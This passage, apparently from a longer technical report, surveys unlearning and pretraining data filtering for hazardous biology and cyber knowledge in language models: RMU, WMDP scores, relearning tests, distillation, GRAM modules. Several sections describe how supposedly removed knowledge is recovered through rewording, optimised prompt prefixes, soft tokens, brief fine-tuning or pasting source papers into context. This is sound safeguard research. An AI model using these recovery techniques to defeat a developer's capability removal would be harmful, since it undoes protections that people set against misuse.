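$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

On that assumption, the share of biology questions Zephyr could answer without guessing fell from about 52% to about 8%. The effect extended to 122 biology questions that Li and colleagues had withheld as too sensitive to release. Zephyr's accuracy on these was similar to its WMDP accuracy both before and after unlearning.

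A fall to chance shows that the model no longer favours the right answers in this format, but it does not show why. The scoring software takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model scores highest. A model that never learned virology would get about 25%, and so would one that knows virology but whose calculations go wrong whenever the subject comes up, which is what RMU is designed to cause. When Li and colleagues ran an automated search for prompts that would draw hazardous answers from the unlearned Yi model, the model produced gibberish. A model that had missed virology in training would probably write fluent but mistaken answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than it removes it, and further training on the cybersecurity forget set restored the lost performance.

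WMDP also does not measure what a model can do. Xu and colleagues note that it covers answers to questions about hazards, not harmful actions. Li and colleagues similarly note that a model with a high score may know many separate facts without being able to combine them into a working plan. They think a low score is more informative, because a model that lacks the facts probably cannot help much. That is reasonable for an unedited model, but after RMU a low score may not mean that the facts are missing.

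### Vaccines and pathogens

The last column of the table shows the main drawback. Zephyr and Yi fell to about the level of guessing on MMLU's virology questions, even though these are ordinary academic questions. Scores on general college biology fell much less, with Zephyr dropping from 68.1% to 63.2%.

Vaccine research shows why the damage was concentrated there. One sample WMDP question is about which mutation often arises when poliovirus adapts to growing in cell culture. Manufacturers of live polio vaccine grow a weakened virus in cell culture and have to watch for mutations that could make it dangerous again. Another 228 questions concern viral vectors, viruses that researchers modify to carry genetic material into cells. Gene therapies and some Covid-19 vaccines use them.

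The overlap also exists inside the model. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by a grid of weights, and a training step changes the layer's output for a hazardous text, with input x_h, by an amount d. The same step changes the output for a vaccine text, with input x_v, by:

$$d \times \frac{x_h \cdot x_v}{x_h \cdot x_h}$$

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. With invented inputs of (3, 4) for the hazardous text and (4, 3) for the vaccine text, the fraction is 24/25, so the vaccine text's output moves 96% as far as the hazardous text's. For a poem with input (4, −3), the fraction is zero and the output doesn't change. The more similarly the model represents two subjects, the harder it is to change its output on one without changing its output on the other.

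A retain set can counteract this, but only for the kinds of text it contains, and Wikipedia articles on general subjects gave virology little protection. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers for the retain set but left them out because RMU worked better when the retain set was clearly different from the text to be unlearned. If the two were too similar, the model could relearn from the retain set what it was meant to unlearn. A developer who tries to preserve more of a model's knowledge of virology therefore risks keeping some of the hazardous knowledge too.

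More precise methods may reduce the damage. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU-style methods for disturbing activations regardless of what they represent, and proposes selecting more carefully which ones to disturb. Xu and colleagues describe PISCES, which edits only the directions in the weights that it links to a particular concept. PISCES reportedly did less damage to other knowledge than the methods it was compared with, but it depends on finding features that belong to that concept alone. Ren and colleagues regard harm to useful abilities as the biggest obstacle to deploying unlearning, and in 2025 they found no commercial product that explicitly offered it.

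More precise unlearning cannot help when the harmful and the useful knowledge are the same fact. If a vaccine manufacturer and an attacker both need to know how a virus changes when grown in culture, removing that fact makes the model less useful to both. Li and colleagues suggest giving ordinary users the unlearned model and letting approved virologists use the original, which would require the developer to keep a copy with the capability intact.

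## Tests of whether unlearned knowledge is gone

Zephyr's near-chance score on WMDP's biology questions after RMU left open whether the knowledge was gone or only disrupted.

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, found two different failures behind almost identical scores. They put reworded biology questions to Zephyr after RMU and after another unlearning method, ELM (Erasure of Language Memory). Both edited models averaged about 30%, compared with 66.5% for the original. The ELM model gave a clear A, B, C or D 90% of the time and was usually wrong. The RMU model did so only 40% of the time, and about 40% of those answers were right. The researchers credited each unusable answer with the 25% that guessing would earn, so the RMU model's total came to:

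$$0.4 \times 40\% + 0.6 \times 25\% = 31\%$$

Unusable answers are poor evidence of what a model knows, and fluent ones can also mislead. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes "spurious unlearning", in which a model rephrases the sensitive fact and the scoring software counts the new wording as forgetting.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. RMU raised Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity about 10,000-fold on the hazardous text and about 100-fold on related text that the model was supposed to keep, but did not affect it on Wikipedia text. Like the gibberish from the unlearned Yi model, an increase this large suggests that unlearning disrupted the model more than it removed knowledge.

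A better test therefore compares the unlearned model with one that never learned the material. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), harmless further training tends to bring the forgotten content back in an unlearned model, but should not do so in a model retrained without that content.

### Asking in other words

The easiest test is to change how the question is asked. Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on models from three families. They rewrote WMDP's questions as poems and conversations, translated them, removed technical terms, or put irrelevant text in front of them.

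One kind of irrelevant text raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%. After correcting for lucky guesses, the share of answers known was about 43%, compared with 55% for the original model. Irrelevant text cannot teach virology, so ELM had left much of the knowledge in place.

RMU held up, as did TAR, a method designed to make a model resist further training. TAR also lowered the model's general scores, so some of its resistance may come from damage to the model. Jang and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the right answer from the models' activations, and found nothing useful in the RMU model. They concluded that RMU and TAR had removed knowledge more robustly.

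The test doesn't justify that conclusion, because nobody can try every wording. Probes can also miss information that is still in the weights, because they read the activations a question produces. Ren and colleagues describe a model that seemed to have forgotten some invented authors after gradient ascent. It answered the full questions incorrectly, but could still give the right answers when it saw only part of a question. In another experiment they cite, an automated search for prompts recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge.

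### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, began with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949 and the training text had said so. If unlearning removes the date completely, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from chance variation in training. With Y for the true answer and U(θ) for the unlearned weights:

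$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate it directly for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an experiment, mainly on Llama 3 8B:

1. Collect 785 facts that the model knows and that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of 20th-century events. Divide them into five groups of 157.
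2. Apply an unlearning method to all 785.
3. Train the unlearned model on the correct answers to four groups, or 628 facts. Call this set T.
4. Test it on the remaining 157, called V.

Learning when one treaty was signed does not reveal when an unrelated bridge opened, so if accuracy on V rises after training on T, the model must have got the answers from its own weights. Roger explains in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* that the training should make the model "try" to answer. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the training makes attempts more common without supplying what the model needs to succeed.

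Deeb and Roger used random birthdays for invented people to check whether training a model on some facts teaches it others. They took a model that had never seen the birthdays, trained it on four of five groups of them, and tested it on the fifth. Its best score was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the training taught it little or nothing about the birthdays in the fifth group.

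They summarised each result as a recovery rate:

$$R = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

"Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?" tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain set, and training on incorrect answers, using event dates, MMLU questions, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. When unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method.

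This figure includes lucky guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back. In a hypothetical case where the original model scored 75% and the unlearned one 66%, R would be 88%. But a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, which gives an R of 33%. Subtracting that 25% from both scores lowers R to 82%, which is still most of the knowledge.

Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, the event dates could still be recovered. They also taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half, so the knowledge had to be intact in the first half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35% after unlearning and rose to 83% after training on T, which shows that the test can detect hidden knowledge.

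Results differed for facts that a model had learned through fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. On the random birthdays, the recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the other two methods, close to what guessing could produce. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes that are easier to reverse. Many unlearning studies use invented facts taught through fine-tuning, so their results may overstate how well unlearning removes knowledge from pre-training.

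A low recovery rate would not prove removal either. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might uncover only the facts in T. The design also does not work for skills. Nobody can divide programming into hundreds of independent pieces, because practice on one piece improves the others.

### When the test teaches the answer

Defenders of unlearning can argue that some tests put back the knowledge they are meant to detect. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, using Phi-1.5 and TOFU, a widely used set of questions about 200 invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU was written, so it could not have known the answers. After they trained it on multiple-choice questions about some of the authors, its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly. It had apparently learned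 patterns in how the questions were written. An unlearned model could improve in the same way without recovering any lost knowledge.

They made a similar argument about prompts found by automated search. In one experiment, a 100-token prefix raised an unlearned model's score on about 1,300 biology questions to nearly 55%. Choosing one of four answers takes 2 bits, so the correct answers amount to about:

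$$1300 \times 2 \times 0.55 = 1430 \text{ bits}$$

The prefix's 100 tokens, each from a vocabulary of nearly 32,000, can carry about 100 × log₂ 32,000, or 1,500 bits, which is enough to hold the answers. This does not show that the prefix contained them, particularly since the search for it used fewer than ten questions. But the search also used the original model's activations as a guide, and that model could give the answers, so they could have entered the prefix that way.

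*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) examines tests that try to extract unlearned knowledge using "soft tokens", which are lists of numbers that a tester adjusts and feeds into the model in place of words. A single soft token was enough to make a model produce 150 random characters that it could not have known. Because these tests can make a model produce text it never learned, a successful extraction doesn't show that the knowledge was still there after unlearning.

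These objections are serious, but Deeb and Roger's result holds up fairly well against them. Their birthday control showed that the training itself taught very little. They had no similar control for event dates or WMDP, because no copy of Llama 3 had been trained on everything except those facts. Hidden patterns may therefore account for part of the recovery there, but they are unlikely to explain nearly all of it. Feng and colleagues themselves regard one result as evidence of weak unlearning. After training on five examples from the retain set, an RMU model's biology score rose from 29.9% to 62.4%, almost matching the original model's 64.4%.

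Feng and colleagues also found that models usually needed fewer examples to recover unlearned knowledge when the training material had the same format as the material used for unlearning. A tester who uses a different format may therefore wrongly conclude that the knowledge is gone.

Multiple-choice scores are also imperfect evidence of recovery. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that only 40–47% of the recovered answers checked seemed genuine. The others came with contradictory reasoning or broken text. A model can regain enough knowledge to pick the right letter without being able to explain or use the answer.

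### Why the knowledge comes back

Ren and colleagues divide unlearning methods into those meant to remove knowledge, such as gradient ascent, and those meant only to suppress it, such as RMU. They conclude that in practice gradient ascent also mostly suppresses knowledge. They found no theory that guarantees a method will remove knowledge from a large language model, and no direct experimental evidence that gradient ascent does so.

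Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on activations. Across many texts, a model's activations vary a lot along a few directions, which the researchers call dominant components, and only slightly along many others, which they call minor components. The dominant components reflect what many texts have in common, while the minor ones hold more of what is particular to each text.

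To see what training undoes, they compared the activations along each direction before unlearning (h_o), after unlearning (h_u) and after relearning (h_r):

$$\text{recovery along } v = \frac{(h_u - h_r) \cdot v}{(h_u - h_o) \cdot v}$$

If the value along one direction starts at 10, falls to 2 after unlearning, and returns to 9.5 after relearning, it has recovered 7.5 of the 8 points it lost, or 94%. In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning mainly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. The minor components recovered much less.

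This would explain why training on some facts brings back others. If unlearning pushes all the facts along the same few directions, correcting the push for T also corrects it for V.

Under simplifying assumptions, Xiao and colleagues derive how recovery grows with the number of training steps, n. With σ² for how much the activations vary along a direction, and c for a constant:

$$\text{recovery} \approx 1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 n}$$

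If cσ² is 0.1 for a dominant direction and 0.001 for a minor one (both numbers are invented), 30 training steps reverse 95% of the change along the first and 3% along the second. But 3,000 steps would reverse 95% of the second change too, so on this formula, unlearning that targets minor components slows recovery but doesn't prevent it. The researchers separately argue that longer training would still fail to rebuild the minor components, because different examples push them in conflicting directions.

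Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), ignores the dominant directions when it calculates the unlearning loss. They combined it with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking changes the outputs of certain layers so that they no longer resemble the originals, and CIR removes the dominant directions from each update to the weights. The table gives accuracy after unlearning and then after training on T, following Deeb and Roger's design:

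| Facts | Original model | RMU | MLP Breaking + CIR | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7 → 54.6% | 20.2 → 37.2% | 25.9 → 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7 → 49.8% | 22.1 → 29.7% | 22.8 → 26.4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0 → 64.3% | 32.7 → 39.4% | 25.9 → 30.9% |

The scores in the last column are close to the 31.2% that Deeb and Roger measured in a model that had never learned the birthdays. General knowledge declined only slightly, with MMLU scores between 63.8% and 64.7%, compared with 65.1% originally. The choice of directions also mattered. When the researchers ignored the same number of random directions, the cybersecurity score after relearning was 37.6%, compared with 31.6% for the chosen directions.

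However, adding MCU to plain RMU lowered the relearned cybersecurity score only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Much of the overall improvement came from CIR, which also avoids the dominant directions, so the explanation may still be right.

Deeb and Roger's test was also small. Its training sets had 628 facts, and someone trying to recover the knowledge could use far more. Xiao and colleagues did not test reworded prompts or check whether storing the weights at lower precision would revive the knowledge.

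### Copying the behaviour into a new model

If hidden knowledge remains in an unlearned model's weights, a developer could discard the weights and keep the model's behaviour. Distillation does this by training a second model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of the first, the teacher.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first showed that a model can behave as if it has unlearned something and still retain it. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on English and Korean text, and a second one, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on both languages until their outputs were nearly identical. By ordinary tests, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean perfectly. But when the researchers then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than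 the oracle. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did.

The researchers got similar results when they tried to make a model that had learned arithmetic lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Unlike the tests on separate facts, these experiments tested skills.

A developer who already had an oracle would not need unlearning, so Lee and colleagues next used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. Students that started from random weights again resisted relearning much better than their teachers, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. Results depended on the teacher. RMU had worked poorly on arithmetic, leaving its model with 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted problems and only 62% on the wanted ones, and the student trained from that model was less resistant than the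 others.

Training a student from nothing is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to destroy. At α = 0 the student starts as an exact copy of the old model, and at α = 1 it keeps none of the old weights. Raising α made the student more resistant, but it also needed more repair.

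At its strongest setting, UNDO made a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing power. For a model whose pre-training took 90 days, that would mean another 54–72 days on the same chips. UNDO reduced labelling much more than computing, because the developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted.

The evidence from a more realistic model is weaker. In tests with Gemma 2 2B and WMDP, UNDO improved resistance to relearning on both biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other robust methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues blame insufficient repair, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. Nobody has yet shown that the full procedure works as well on a large commercial model as it did on Korean and multiplication.

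### The cost of learning it again

Anyone with enough data and computing power can teach a model almost anything, so no method can make a capability impossible to regain. A workable standard for removal is that regaining it costs about as much as teaching it to a model that never had it. Let C(M, a) be the cost of training model M to reach accuracy a:

$$r = \frac{C(M_{\text{unlearned}},\, a)}{C(M_{\text{never learned}},\, a)}$$

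The ratio r is the training time an unlearned model needs to reach a given test score, divided by the time needed by a model that never learned the subject. If r is close to 1, the method has removed the capability, and if r is close to 0, it has only suppressed it. Suppose the model that never learned the subject needs 50 hours of training to reach 60% on a test. An unlearned model that gets there in 15 minutes has an r of 0.005, while one that takes 45 hours has an r of 0.9. The comparison works for skills as well as facts, because both models receive the same training and both benefit from anything new it teaches.

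It also answers part of Feng and colleagues' objection. *BLADE* (2026) introduces a method that far outperformed its rivals when a language model judged its answers about the fictional authors in TOFU. Its performance fell after a single pass of training on the forgotten material. That drop is hard to interpret on its own because the training contained the answers. A control model that had never seen the authors, given the same training, would show how much of the change came from learning the answers during that training.

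Some researchers do include such a control, a model that never saw the forgotten data. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned with its method regained TOFU knowledge more slowly than those unlearned with gradient ascent or NPO, but still faster than a retrained model. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), which changes how training updates each weight matrix, reports a closer match. Its version of NPO produced a model that stayed close to the control throughout the relearning test, though the test used only a tenth of the forgotten data, or 1% of the full data set.

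A short test can only set a lower limit on r. If the control model needs 50 hours and the tester stops after one, an unlearned model that has not recovered could have an r of 0.03 or 0.9. Lee and colleagues' arithmetic test ran for 500 steps, which is unusually long relative to the original model's 1,000 steps of training. For a model pre-trained for months, a few hundred steps would be a tiny fraction of the original training.

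How high r needs to be depends on who can train the model. Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough for many commercial products, as long as the model does not reproduce the material in expected use. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers might accept a method that holds up against reworded questions but fails a relearning test, since users cannot retrain the model unless the company lets them. If the weights are open, anyone can retrain the model, and a low r means that restoring the knowledge takes little training.

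Measuring r for a large model is difficult because it requires a second model that never learned the capability, and a developer that had trained such a model could release it instead.

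## Keeping a capability from being learned

A developer that wants to keep a model from learning about a subject can remove the relevant text from the training data before training. This method, called data filtering, withdraws access in a way that does affect the weights, because training never makes the adjustments the missing text would have caused. It also goes further than a publisher's refusal, which withholds only that publisher's pages, because the developer can search the whole collection for the subject.

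### From a subject to a training set

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning biology that is close to what a weapon-maker would need, the area that Li and colleagues' WMDP questions cover. Their full filtering procedure works like this:

1. Define the unwanted subject. The researchers started from 24,453 biology documents in a WMDP forget set and had a language model list the key terms in them.
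2. Screen every document for those terms. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the training data without further checks. About 92% of documents passed at this point.
3. Classify the rest. A small language model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, estimates the probability that each remaining document belongs to the unwanted subject.
4. Remove the documents whose probability is above a chosen threshold, and fill the gap with other text so that the model still trains on the same amount.
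5. Train a new model from random weights on the result.

The keyword search is cheap, and the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

Both stages make mistakes. Suppose a corpus has one million documents, of which 10,000 concern the unwanted subject. The keyword screen flags 85,000 documents, including 9,800 of those 10,000. The classifier recognises 95% of the unwanted documents it sees and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. (The numbers are invented, but the screen flags about the same share as O'Brien's did.) The two stages together then give:

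$$\text{removed correctly} = 0.95 \times 9{,}800 = 9{,}310$$

$$\text{missed} = 10{,}000 - 9{,}310 = 690, \qquad \text{harmless but lost} = 0.05 \times 75{,}200 = 3{,}760$$

A developer could also use either stage alone:

| Filter | Unwanted documents missed | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 200 | 75,200 |
| Classifier only | 500 | 49,500 |
| Keywords, then classifier | 690 | 3,760 |

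On a test with equal numbers of harmless and unwanted documents, 95% of the classifier's flags would be correct. On the whole corpus, only 16% would be, because harmless documents outnumber unwanted ones by 99 to 1. The losses would not be random, since a harmless document that contains several of the terms and is wrongly flagged is more likely to be about vaccines than about cooking.

### What the filtered models knew

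O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on the unfiltered data. For another, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the keyword screen flagged, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A third model had the same main stage, but in the final stage they used the classifier and kept some of the flagged documents.

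The researchers found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so they used two stricter versions. For the first, they discarded questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. The filtered models did worse on this version than the unfiltered model, but better than models that had undergone circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts activations on hazardous text. For the second, they scored each answer separately without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models performed at chance. Tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects outside biology showed no apparent loss overall.

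Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction, because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would earn:

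$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 0.33$$

The calculation is right, but the unfiltered model already scored close to chance, so it had little hazardous knowledge to lose. Scores on general academic questions, code and prose did not drop significantly.

The experiment also showed how hard it is to choose a classifier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of the forbidden content, performed best on Anthropic's test documents but cost too much to run on the whole corpus. When the researchers used it as a second check after a smaller classifier, the combined filter slightly raised the model's score on the hazardous questions. They suspect the test documents, which a language model had written, were unlike real training documents.

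Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, provide further support, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They hid individual medical tokens from the model instead of dropping whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse than normal on biology, and its scores in other subjects didn't noticeably change. Some of the filtered models' answers to health questions were repetitive. Others were closer to ordinary ignorance than RMU's gibberish was, because they were coherent but false, such as a claim that dry lips can be a symptom of heart disease.

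It is harder to tell how much filtering has shaped the models people use. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention filtering harmful content, but that none gives precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing unnecessary personal data and "not safe for work" content from a language model's training data, and leaves tailored filtering for "individual harms" to the future. Specialised biological models provide clearer cases. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. ESM3-open's developers excluded a large set of viral proteins.

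### How much training undoes a filter

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to teach their filtered models the missing biology. The models substantially resisted this training for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models with the other safeguards could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge, as one would expect if they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

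With a perfect filter, the ratio r is 1 by definition, because the filtered model is the model that never learned the subject. But r compares two costs, and both may be low. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of O'Brien's training runs would cost about $50 in computing. In their own experiments, they filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models with up to 3 billion weights. The models became worse at predictions about viral proteins but stayed about as good on other proteins. Training on the removed data restored almost all of the lost performance for less than $80.

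O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much training. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good data, since the WMDP data sets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. That argument is plausible for specialised weapons knowledge but much weaker for proteins, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

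In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found far less resistance than O'Brien did. They filtered medical documents out of the training data for a model with about a billion weights. The model then needed training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The difference may come partly from the tests. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style, whereas WMDP questions require knowing particular facts.

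Glarou and Jaggi made the subject harder to learn by also using the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of those documents. The model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its predictions of general text got only slightly worse. In effect, they pushed r well above 1, so the subject was harder to teach to this model than to one that simply hadn't learned it. Even so, 2.1 million tokens is tiny compared with the roughly 20 billion in the original training.

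### What a filter misses and what else it removes

A model can learn from passages too short for a document classifier to notice. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. This is one reason they filter individual tokens, but labelling tokens is error-prone. When they deliberately made their labels less accurate, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, especially in larger models, but it makes the model somewhat worse at everything else.

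A model can also infer filtered-out knowledge from text that passes the filter, just as the assistant could calculate the firm's freight costs from other figures. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well their largest models ranked the effects of mutations. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the average correlation between the rankings and laboratory results by 0.34 for retroviruses but by only 0.02 for the influenza family. Perhaps the filtered model learned enough about influenza from other proteins, or perhaps the unfiltered model had learned little about it.

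Broad skills are harder to filter out of training data than facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text. Ruis and colleagues found that reasoning draws on many documents, which suggests that skills would also be hard to filter out. For example, removing hacking manuals might have made little difference to Claude Mythos Preview's skill at writing exploits.

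A filter broad enough to work will also remove knowledge that people need. Glarou and Jaggi measured the loss on correct answers to exam questions, which is higher when the model assigns them a lower probability. Filtering out medical knowledge, with no other method, raised the loss by 1.27 for medicine, but also by 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, and points out that the same method can suppress any information somebody considers unwanted.

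The developer also has to decide what to leave out before training. If it leaves out virology and later wants the model to know it, it has to train the model further. Offering different knowledge to different customers requires a separate model for each combination. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) regard this as too expensive for the largest models.

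### Supplying the missing knowledge in the context

A user can get around a filter without any training by giving the model the missing information. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert who had not seen the abstract and trivial for one who had. The filtered models performed well when the abstract was in the context. With q for the question, d for the abstract and θ′ for the weights trained on filtered data:

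$$P(\text{correct} \mid q;\ \theta') \text{ is low}, \qquad P(\text{correct} \mid d, q;\ \theta') \text{ is high}$$

A search tool that finds the abstract would have the same effect as a user who pastes it in. Because the questions were so easy with the abstract, the test shows that the models could read and use a stated fact, not that they could plan a dangerous experiment. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models fail even when given the abstract. But further training combined with the abstract defeated every defence the researchers tested.

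*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that this problem affects any method of removing knowledge. Even perfect removal only produces a model identical to one that never saw the material. Such a model can still learn from its context, so anyone who supplies the material can make it behave as if the material had never been removed.

In their example, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and that a zebra is big, striped and gallops. The developer removes everything about tigers, but when a user explains that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would also have to remove "big" and "striped", and the model could then no longer recognise a zebra. Similarly, a model that can help with school chemistry keeps much of what it would need to follow a description of something dangerous.

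Shumailov and colleagues conclude that a developer who wants to control what a model does must also filter its inputs and outputs for as long as people use it. They accept that this filtering has limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

One objection is that a person who can supply the document already has the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues say something similar about search tools, which people can use without a model. The objection is convincing when the user wants a single fact, but less so when the user has fifty technical papers and cannot understand them, because the model may be able to explain and combine them. How well this works depends on the task, and Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that models cannot perfectly solve every task from a description alone.

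These results support the enabled-abilities claim. Once a developer has kept a subject out of the weights, run-time access can determine whether the model succeeds at a task that depends on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that hosts its own model could filter biology with both helpful and harmful uses out of the training data, then connect the model to a library of that material only when it is working for trusted users. If the company cut off a virologist's access to the library, the model could no longer answer her specialised questions, and reconnecting her would restore the ability without any training.

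Withdrawing access to the library works only if the papers were filtered out of the training data and the model can't get them from any other source. A virologist who saved the papers before losing access could paste them into the prompt, and the model would read them as well as before.

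## Models built with removable capabilities

Data filtering gives a developer one model with a fixed gap in its knowledge. Roland and colleagues wanted a single model whose gaps the developer could choose after training. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), gives the model a module, which is a small, separate group of weights, for each sensitive subject. If the developer leaves out the virology module, the rest of the model should behave as if it had never trained on virology papers. The strong form of the enabled-abilities claim would then be nearly true for virology, because removing the module changes the model itself as well as what surrounds it.

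### A core and its modules

Each layer of a language model contains a block of weights called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) that transforms the activations. GRAM keeps this block as the "core" and adds a much smaller block beside it for each subject that the developer may want to remove. The layer then adds up the outputs of the blocks in use:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

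Here h_in is the list of activations entering the layer, E₁ is the core, and the other E's are the modules. mᵢ is 1 if block i is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. Suppose a layer has only two activations. If the core outputs (2, 1) and the virology module outputs (0.5, −0.4), the layer passes on (2.5, 0.6) when the module is on. When it is off, the layer passes on only the core's (2, 1), so later layers receive nothing from the module.

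The switch would achieve little after ordinary training, because each virology paper would also have changed the core. GRAM therefore controls which weights learn from which text:

- On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns, but the core learns from only some batches, chosen at random.
- On general text, the core runs and learns. Sometimes a randomly chosen module runs and learns with it, so that the core gets used to working with modules on and off.
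- A module that is off for a batch doesn't change.

With θ_v for the module's weights and θ_c for all the weights that the subjects share, the update on virology text is:

$$\theta_v \leftarrow \theta_v - \eta \, \nabla_{\theta_v} L, \qquad \theta_c \leftarrow \theta_c - b \, \eta \, \nabla_{\theta_c} L$$

The number b is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simplified account in which the shared weights are frozen whenever the model learns from virology text, which would mean p = 0. In the main experiments p was 0.3 or 0.5, so the shared weights did learn some virology.

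### The compute ratio

To measure how much a model has lost, Roland and colleagues convert its loss into training time. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data, as a baseline, and record its loss on each subject along the way. Then they find the step at which the baseline had the same loss as the model they are testing. With ℓ(M) for the tested model's loss on a subject, ℓ(B) for the baseline's final loss, and L⁻¹ for the step at which the baseline reached a given loss:

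$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell(M))}{L^{-1}(\ell(B))}$$

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps, and the model without its virology module has the same loss on virology text as the baseline had after 6,000 steps. The model's compute ratio is then 0.6. A ratio of 1 means that the model predicts the text as well as the finished baseline.

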